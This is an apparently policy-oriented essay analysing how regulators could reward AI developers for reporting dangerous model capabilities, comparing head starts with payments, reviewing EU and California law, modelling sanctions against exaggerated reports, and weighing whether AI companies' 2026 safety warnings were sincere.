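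An AI developer with a head start could hold up its rivals even more easily than Andrx did. Suppose A and B both have adequate safeguards four months after A's report, and the law bars B from releasing a comparable model until two months after A does. If A releases at month four, B can release at month six, but if A waits until month ten, B has to wait until month twelve. Nobody would need to pay A to wait, because A already sells the best model on the market and profits from keeping newer models off it.

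The regulator could prevent this by starting the two months on a fixed date, but then A would lose part of its reward every day that its safeguards weren't ready. That would give A a reason to rush the safeguards on the model with the dangerous capability. A better rule would start the two months when the regulator approves A's safeguards, whether or not A releases the model. A could then take as long as it needed to make the model safe. To stop A from taking longer than that, the regulator would also have to let B go ahead if A wasn't ready by a final deadline of perhaps six months.

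Even with those rules, it is uncomfortable that a head start makes B keep a safe model off the market only because A reported first. Generic drug companies accept a similar delay, but they know about it before they decide to develop a drug, and the patents would have kept most of them out anyway.

### A head start compared with a fixed payment

A big advantage of a head start is that the government doesn't have to pay for it. It also directly restores some of the competitive position a developer gives up by reporting. But its value depends on how much business the developer can win in that time.

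Suppose A is the leader and D is a much smaller developer, and each has found a dangerous capability. Because of the restriction it expects, A will report only if the reward is worth more than $1 billion to it. D has less to lose and needs more than $150 million. For every month in which it alone can sell a new model, A earns an extra $600 million. D earns an extra $40 million, because it has few customers and couldn't get enough computing power to serve many more at short notice. (How large a reward each developer needs depends mostly on coverage, as explained earlier. All of these figures are invented.)

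| | A, the leader | D, the smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward it needs | more than $1,000 million | more than $150 million |
| Value of a two-month head start | 2 × 600 = $1,200 million | 2 × 40 = $80 million |
| Value of a fixed payment | $200 million | $200 million |
| Reports for the head start? | yes | no |
| Reports for the payment? | no | yes |

Only A would report in return for the head start, and only D would report in return for the payment. A payment of just over $1 billion would persuade both, but that is almost seven times what D would need, and a government would find it hard to explain giving that much money to a company for building something dangerous.

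Cash may be worth more to D than the table shows, because a small company often can't borrow what it needs to train its next model. Four of the drug companies GAO spoke to thought vouchers might matter more to small companies, and one small non-profit had relied entirely on selling its voucher to make its drug available.

If the law let developers sell a head start, D could report, collect the head start and sell it to A. The price would fall between $80 million, its value to D, and $1,200 million, its value to A. The midpoint is $640 million, over four times what D needs. Drug companies routinely sell the vouchers they win. Of the 16 vouchers that GAO found companies had used by September 2019, 12 had been bought from the original winner.

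But selling the reward would defeat part of its purpose. A could buy a lead over B without reporting anything, and it might be less willing to report its own findings if it could buy the reward instead. It would make more sense for D to sell a faster review, because that wouldn't hold back B's model.

A head start also makes developers fear coming second, because the runner-up has to wait while its rival sells. Suppose A would lose $500 million if B got the two-month head start instead, and A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will report if A doesn't. Reporting is then worth 1,200 + (0.4 × 500) = $1,400 million to A. A government payment doesn't create this fear, because A is no worse off when B receives it.

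A head start works best for developers competing closely for the lead, and a payment works best for smaller developers. A regulator could let the first reporter choose, perhaps between a two-month head start and $200 million, so that the offer appeals to both groups. The drawback is that the leading developer is the most likely to choose the head start, which would put it further ahead.

### What AI law offered by the end of 2026

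The European Union's AI Act already lets a developer's behaviour affect its fine. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company that provides a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also consider any commitments the company made to it directly or under a relevant code of practice, which is a set of detailed promises about how to follow the Act.

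Article 101 doesn't mention companies that report themselves, and it gives no credit for being first. A prompt report might still help a little by ending the breach sooner. But any company that makes commitments can get credit for them, even if it has never reported anything.

A vague prospect of a smaller fine would rarely make a company confess. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. Suppose it has skipped required tests, expects the maximum fine if the Commission finds out, and puts the chance of that at 10%. Silence then has an expected cost of €150 million. If reporting halved the fine, the developer would pay €750 million for certain. Reporting would be cheaper only if the discount exceeded 90%, which helps explain why antitrust authorities offer the first company full immunity.

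The same discount would be worth much less to a small developer. If its turnover were €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the €15 million ceiling would apply. Even complete forgiveness would save it at most a hundredth of what it could save the larger company. Neither company would gain anything if it had followed the rules and found that its model was dangerous.

California considered giving AI developers strong protection from liability for certification rather than for reporting. The first AI version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later version only made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care,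 which the person suing could try to disprove. They also show that the final version dropped this presumption.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed that version on September 9, 2026. It sets up a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks, but doesn't require developers to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

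That protection is weak. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the exact meaning is unclear, but suggests courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. A plaintiff might also use the audit against the company, for example if the auditor had warned about the danger and the company released the model anyway. A developer deciding whether to look for dangers could therefore reasonably see an audit as a risk as well as a protection.

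SB 813 doesn't reward a developer for reporting a dangerous capability. The audits it covers check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law, not what its model can do. Being audited first also brings no advantage, since a developer audited after all its rivals can use its audit in court in the same way.

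## How to keep the reward from encouraging exaggerated reports

A reward large enough to make developers report dangerous capabilities could also lead them to exaggerate. In the laboratory experiment on leniency, players who could earn a reward seem to have formed cartels mostly to report them. An AI developer could seek a reward without even creating a danger, by reporting an ambiguous test result as a firm one.

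### Four kinds of inaccurate report

Later tests will fail to confirm some reports, and the regulator should not treat all of these alike:

| Kind of report | What the developer believes | What it tells the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | its tests show the capability | the model has the capability |
| Precautionary report | it doesn't know | it can't rule the capability out |
| Early report to hold a place | it has a worrying result and more tests to run | its evidence is incomplete |
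| Exaggerated report | its evidence is weak, or the danger modest | the evidence is strong, or the danger severe |

Whether a report is precautionary or exaggerated depends on what the developer knew when it filed, not on how the tests turned out. OpenAI's August statement about Astra was a precautionary report, and it would have been accurate even if the September tests had found nothing. A developer that claims certainty without good evidence has exaggerated, even if its guess turns out to be right.

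Severity is harder to judge than certainty. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the problem with Fable 5 was, and honest experts can draw different conclusions from the same test. A rule against exaggeration should therefore focus on checkable facts. For example, a developer exaggerates if it truthfully reports that its model broke into a hardened system but omits that the model succeeded once in 400 attempts and that an engineer gave it the crucial hint.

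### Who gains from exaggerating

A developer that is far behind would lose little from a restriction. It can't credibly claim to have the most advanced capabilities, but it could report early signs of one and argue that the leader's stronger model must be more dangerous. A cap on capability would then let it catch up.

A leading developer has a reason to exaggerate if a rival is about to overtake it, as explained earlier. It might also exaggerate to bring about rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in 1983 as raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. Unlike selling below cost to drive rivals out, this strategy doesn't require the company to lose money for years first.

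Suppose an alarming report persuades Congress to make every developer spend $100 million a year on testing and monitoring. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $200 million. The large company gains overall if the start-up raises its prices or gives up, and this brings the large company more than $100 million a year in extra profit.

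Other companies may exaggerate because they want to seem powerful, since a report also advertises the model. This motive is probably strongest when a company is about to raise money.

The main natural protection against exaggerated reports is that a developer that exaggerates brings a restriction on itself. Restricting all developers equally weakens that protection, because the exaggerator's rivals are held back too.

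### When exaggeration pays

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from a published model. As before, R is the first-in reward and C is what the restriction costs the developer. B is what the developer gains from the restriction on its rivals, p is the chance that the regulator exposes the exaggeration, and F is the sanction. If the regulator exposes the developer before it pays the reward or restricts anyone, exaggeration pays when

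(1 − p)(R + B − C) > pF

With R = 40, B = 60, C = 70 and p = 0.3, the left side is 0.7 × 30 = 21, so the sanction must exceed 21/0.3 = 70 to deter the developer.

In this example, the developer would have no reason to exaggerate without the reward, because exaggerating would leave it at 60 − 70 = −10. But if B were 100, exaggerating would gain the developer 30 even without a reward, so the government would need the same sanction for any scheme that restricts rivals.

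The size of the sanction needed also depends on when the exaggeration is exposed. Suppose that B is 100, there is no reward, and the regulator restricts everyone immediately and exposes the exaggeration only afterwards. The developer has already gained 30 by then, so the sanction has to exceed 30/0.3 = 100 instead of 70.

### Why sanctions frighten honest developers

An honest developer can't be sure that the regulator will believe it. Suppose it has the same 30 to gain as the exaggerator, and there is some chance that the regulator will wrongly punish it. A sanction that is too low won't deter the exaggerator, and one that is too high will silence the honest developer:

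| Chance of punishing an honest report | Sanctions that deter exaggeration without silencing honesty |
|---|---|
| 5% | 70 to 570 |
| 10% | 70 to 270 |
| 20% | 70 to 120 |
| 25% | 70 to 90 |
| 30% or more | none |

So sanctions work only if the regulator is more likely to punish an exaggerated report than an honest one, and when tests are uncertain the difference may be small. Honest developers with less to gain from reporting are also easier to deter. If B is only 35, reporting is worth 5, and even with a 10% chance of wrongful punishment, any sanction above 45 would stop the developer from reporting. Any sanction large enough to deter the exaggerator would then also deter this developer.

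*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) studies a similar problem with employees who accuse their company of fraud. In its model, the employee receives a reward if a court convicts the company and pays a sanction if the court acquits it. The court sometimes convicts innocent companies and acquits guilty ones. The employee accuses the company if the odds of conviction are greater than the sanction divided by the reward.

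Suppose the court convicts 80% of guilty companies and 10% of innocent ones. The odds of conviction are then 4 to 1 for a true accusation and 1 to 9 for a false one. Employees will make only true accusations if the sanction is between a ninth of the reward and four times the reward. In this simple version, a sanction equal to the reward works whenever the court is right more often than not about both guilty and innocent companies.

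Courts may demand stronger proof when a witness stands to be paid. Suppose the court now convicts only 2% of innocent companies, but also only 55% of guilty ones. The odds that a true accusation leads to a conviction fall to 55 to 45, or about 1.2. If the sanction is twice the reward, honest employees who would have come forward before now stay silent. If the court demands too little proof, employees accuse innocent and guilty companies alike, and companies have less reason to behave because they will face accusations anyway. Buccirossi and colleagues find that greater accuracy is the only change that clearly helps, because it reduces both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals.

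The paper also considers retaliation, which harms the employee whether or not the accusation is true. The restriction on an AI developer's own model has much the same effect. If the loss from retaliation is 70 and the court is as accurate as in the first example, an honest employee needs a reward of more than 87.5 even if there is no sanction. With a reward of 100, the sanction has to stay below 50. When reporting itself causes a large loss, the reward may therefore have to be much larger than the sanction.

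American experience with whistleblower rewards is fairly encouraging. According to FREE Policy Briefs, which publishes summaries of economic research, only a few anecdotal cases of malicious or false reports are known. Buccirossi and colleagues cite a study of fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, in which employees exposed 41% of the frauds in industries where rewards were available, compared with 14% elsewhere.

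A regulator will probably make more mistakes than a court hearing a fraud case, because the court can look at invoices and emails about things that have already happened, while the regulator has to judge what a model could do.

### When fear of punishment produces too many reports

Honest developers can also make reports less useful by filing too many. If the penalty for concealment is high, a developer may report every model, including those it thinks are probably safe.

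*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) analyses this problem in banking. Banks have to tell the authorities about transactions that might be money laundering. They face a fine for failing to report one that turns out to be criminal, but no penalty for reporting an innocent one. When the fine is too high, banks report transactions that barely seem suspicious. In the extreme case they report everything, and the authorities learn no more than if the banks had reported nothing.

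The same could happen with AI. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a dangerous capability. Developers' tests flag 8 of those 10, but also 18 of the 90 safe models. A report costs $1 million to prepare, and the regulator eventually discovers every unreported danger.

- **With a $20 million penalty**, developers report only the 26 flagged models, and eight of the reports (31%) are correct. An unflagged model has a 2 in 74 chance of being dangerous, so staying silent about it has an expected cost of about $540,000, which is less than the cost of a report.
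- **With a $100 million penalty**, staying silent about an unflagged model has an expected cost of $2.7 million, so developers report all 100 models. Only 10% of the reports are correct, which is no better than picking a model at random.

American banking figures fit the theory. Takáts notes that fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Each year from 1997 to 2000, banks and similar institutions filed an average of about 20,000 more reports than the year before, and from 2001 to 2004 the average yearly increase was about 45,000. But prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although the estimated amount of money laundering stayed roughly constant.

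This is only suggestive, since prosecutors' priorities probably changed after the attacks of September 2001. Pressure can also produce useful reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

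Takáts suggests lower fines, a fee that banks pay for each report, and a period without fines for banks that report well. He also argues that fines should fall when the harm from money laundering rises, because the government will investigate more and banks will already face a greater chance of a fine. A regulator worried about biological weapons would probably be inclined to raise fines instead.

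An AI developer that expects a report to bring a restriction already faces something like a very high reporting fee, so it is unlikely to file too many reports. Excessive reporting is a more serious problem for precautionary reports, if they bring no restriction but protect the developer from a later penalty. One remedy is to let developers state how likely they think the danger is, whereas a bank in Takáts's model can only report a transaction or not report it. The regulator could then rank a report that gives a 5% chance below one that gives 60%, even if every developer reported every model.

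### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The most useful safeguard is to have an outside laboratory repeat the developer's tests on the same model, because this makes the regulator's assessments more accurate. The laboratory should then run new tests that the developer hasn't seen. Otherwise a developer could train its model on the published tests to make it look more dangerous.

Replication can make a true report look false or an exaggerated one look true. An outside laboratory may lack the skill or time to bring out a real capability. If hardly anyone outside the company has the necessary expertise, the supposedly independent check may depend on the developer's own staff. Comparing developers is harder still. OpenAI has proposed tracking how intelligent models are by their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged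 that companies calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

The regulator could also pay the reward only after tests confirm the finding. But a developer that exaggerates would still benefit as soon as its rivals are restricted. Late payment is also hard on an honest start-up that needs the money now.

If a developer receives the reward and the regulator later learns that it withheld evidence, it should have to repay the money. Repayment alone is a weak deterrent because it only puts the developer back where it was before the reward. In the earlier calculation, a developer that is exposed loses the reward, but exaggeration is still profitable when the sanction is zero. The regulator would also need complete test records to discover what the developer had withheld, so it could require developers to keep every result,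 including failures. A determined developer might still run its most revealing tests without recording them.

The short automatic restriction suggested earlier would also limit how much a developer that exaggerates can gain from its rivals being restricted. Suppose the full restriction lasts four months and B, which is 60, builds up evenly over that time. If the restriction ends after one month because nobody has confirmed the danger, the developer gains only 15 from it.

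A one-month restriction can still seriously hurt a rival that is about to launch a product, and a developer could file one claim after another to extend the disruption. The regulator could refuse to impose a second automatic restriction for a developer whose first claim failed, but the second claim might be true. Also, if the tests take longer than a month, the restriction will end automatically even if the danger is real.

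Finally, the law could punish only reports made in bad faith, not honest mistakes. The regulator would then have to prove what the developer knew, so it would catch fewer exaggerators. Suppose the chance of punishing an exaggerator falls from 30% to 10%, and the chance of punishing an honest developer falls from 20% to 1%. The sanction would then have to exceed 270 rather than 70 to deter exaggeration, but it could reach 2,970 rather than 120 before it deterred honest reports. A heavy sanction for a narrowly defined offence therefore seems better than a light sanction for a broad one.

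A small company may not be able to pay a heavy fine. Buccirossi and colleagues make the same point about employees and conclude that the law needs criminal penalties for fraudulent claims. AI executives could sign reports under penalty of perjury, as many American whistleblowers do. Internal messages would probably be the best evidence of bad faith, but the regulator might never see them unless employees could safely hand them over.

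None of these safeguards works well when tests can't show whether a model has the reported capability. A model might explain many of the steps in making a pathogen, for example, but nobody could safely check whether it would help a novice complete the rest. If the regulator rewards such reports, developers can collect rewards for claims that nobody can disprove, but if it refuses, a developer sincerely worried about one of the worst dangers gets no reward for reporting it.

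A reasonable compromise would be a small payment for completing every test the regulator asks for, whatever the result, and closer monitoring of the model instead of a long restriction. The developer would then gain too little to make lying worthwhile. But it would also have less reason to report the dangers that are hardest to test, and this may be unavoidable.

### Were the warnings of 2026 sincere?

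By 2026 people were already arguing about whether AI companies exaggerate. The argument was mainly about public warnings and proposed laws, but companies could have similar motives to exaggerate in reports to a regulator.

The best-known critic is David Sacks, who was the White House's lead adviser on AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). Regulatory capture means that companies gain control of the rules meant to control them. Sacks didn't claim that Anthropic had invented the dangers, and earlier that year he had called loss of control and widespread job losses legitimate worries, but "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for" (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic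 Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay, which called for mandatory audits as well as the risk assessments, embedded evaluators and speed limits described earlier. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his objection that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is essentially the argument about raising rivals' costs.

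*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raises the related concern that the large American companies are warning about risk just as cheaper open-weight models from China erode their commercial advantage.

These charges fit Amodei's proposals only partly. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the law would apply only to frontier companies, so most start-ups wouldn't face the costs that Sacks describes unless lawmakers set the threshold lower. Amodei would also let states impose stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would more likely ask to be exempt from both. But he also wants export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres, which would hold back the rivals that Stokel-Walker has in mind.

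A company's private lobbying may reveal more about its motives than a published essay. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to UA.News, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

### What the delays cost

The best argument for the companies' sincerity is that they have slowed themselves down. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Besides the six-week training delay, he announced that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety work, and more than 100 other employees were moving. OpenAI also made a sacrifice in September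 when it paused training and evaluating its most capable models.

It is hard to measure how much a developer loses by being cautious, however. Amodei expected Anthropic's smaller research projects, which continued during the delay, to make up for some of the lost time. He also presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Caution can also bring benefits, and he says many people have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices.

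Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's shares began trading on November 19. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the six-week delay made headlines. The blog takes this as a sign that investors didn't see the delay as harmful to the company, but it concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for other reasons.

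The blog also notes that Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a training delay of "more than a month" on October 26, so the November announcement presented an already disclosed delay as leadership. But the prospectus is some of the better evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement in it could have serious legal consequences. The blog accepts that the company probably did postpone something.

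A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic wanted to slow down a rival. Freedom Bunker reports that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October and said the last one led a ranking of AI coding agents. A legal speed limit would help a company whose competitor was moving that quickly. The timing fits, but Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September, before those releases.

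Together, the delays make it hard to believe that the warnings were only marketing. A company that cared only about sales probably wouldn't have moved so many people away from improving its models. But a six-week delay is a fairly small sacrifice for a company that had just raised $81.3 billion, so it doesn't show how much more Anthropic would give up.

A developer can also be both sincere and self-interested. Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, thought Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. He cites Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but thought the company hypocritical, because it benefits from treating safety as a problem while it continues to build AI. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes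 doesn't.

### Evidence that would help settle the question

A warning can be true or false whatever the developer's motive, so the regulator should test the model first and consider motive only when deciding whether to punish someone.

The body granting the reward could judge a company's motive by what the company does when a warning hurts only itself. B in the earlier calculation is then zero, so the company gains nothing at its rivals' expense. For example, OpenAI restricted its own work with Astra in August, and no rival had to follow. Those restrictions are better evidence of sincerity than supporting a law that binds every company would be, although OpenAI may still have benefited from seeming powerful or responsible.

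A company could also make its delays easier to verify. If Anthropic had given an embedded evaluator its training schedule in September, the evaluator could have confirmed in November that the date had moved. The evaluator could also compare internal test results with what the company tells the regulator, investors and customers. A large gap between private estimates and public warnings would be strong evidence of exaggeration.

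It would also help to see whether a company's position changes as it gains or loses ground to rivals. A developer that supports a speed limit only when a rival is catching up looks strategic. Its support is probably sincere if it backs the same limit when it is behind and the limit would lock in its rival's lead.

The regulator could compare a developer's warnings with later test results. If a developer gives ten dangers a 70% chance of being real and tests confirm about seven, its estimates look honest. If tests confirm only one, the developer is either exaggerating or bad at judging its own models. But frontier developers may report only one or two serious findings a year, so building this record could take many years.
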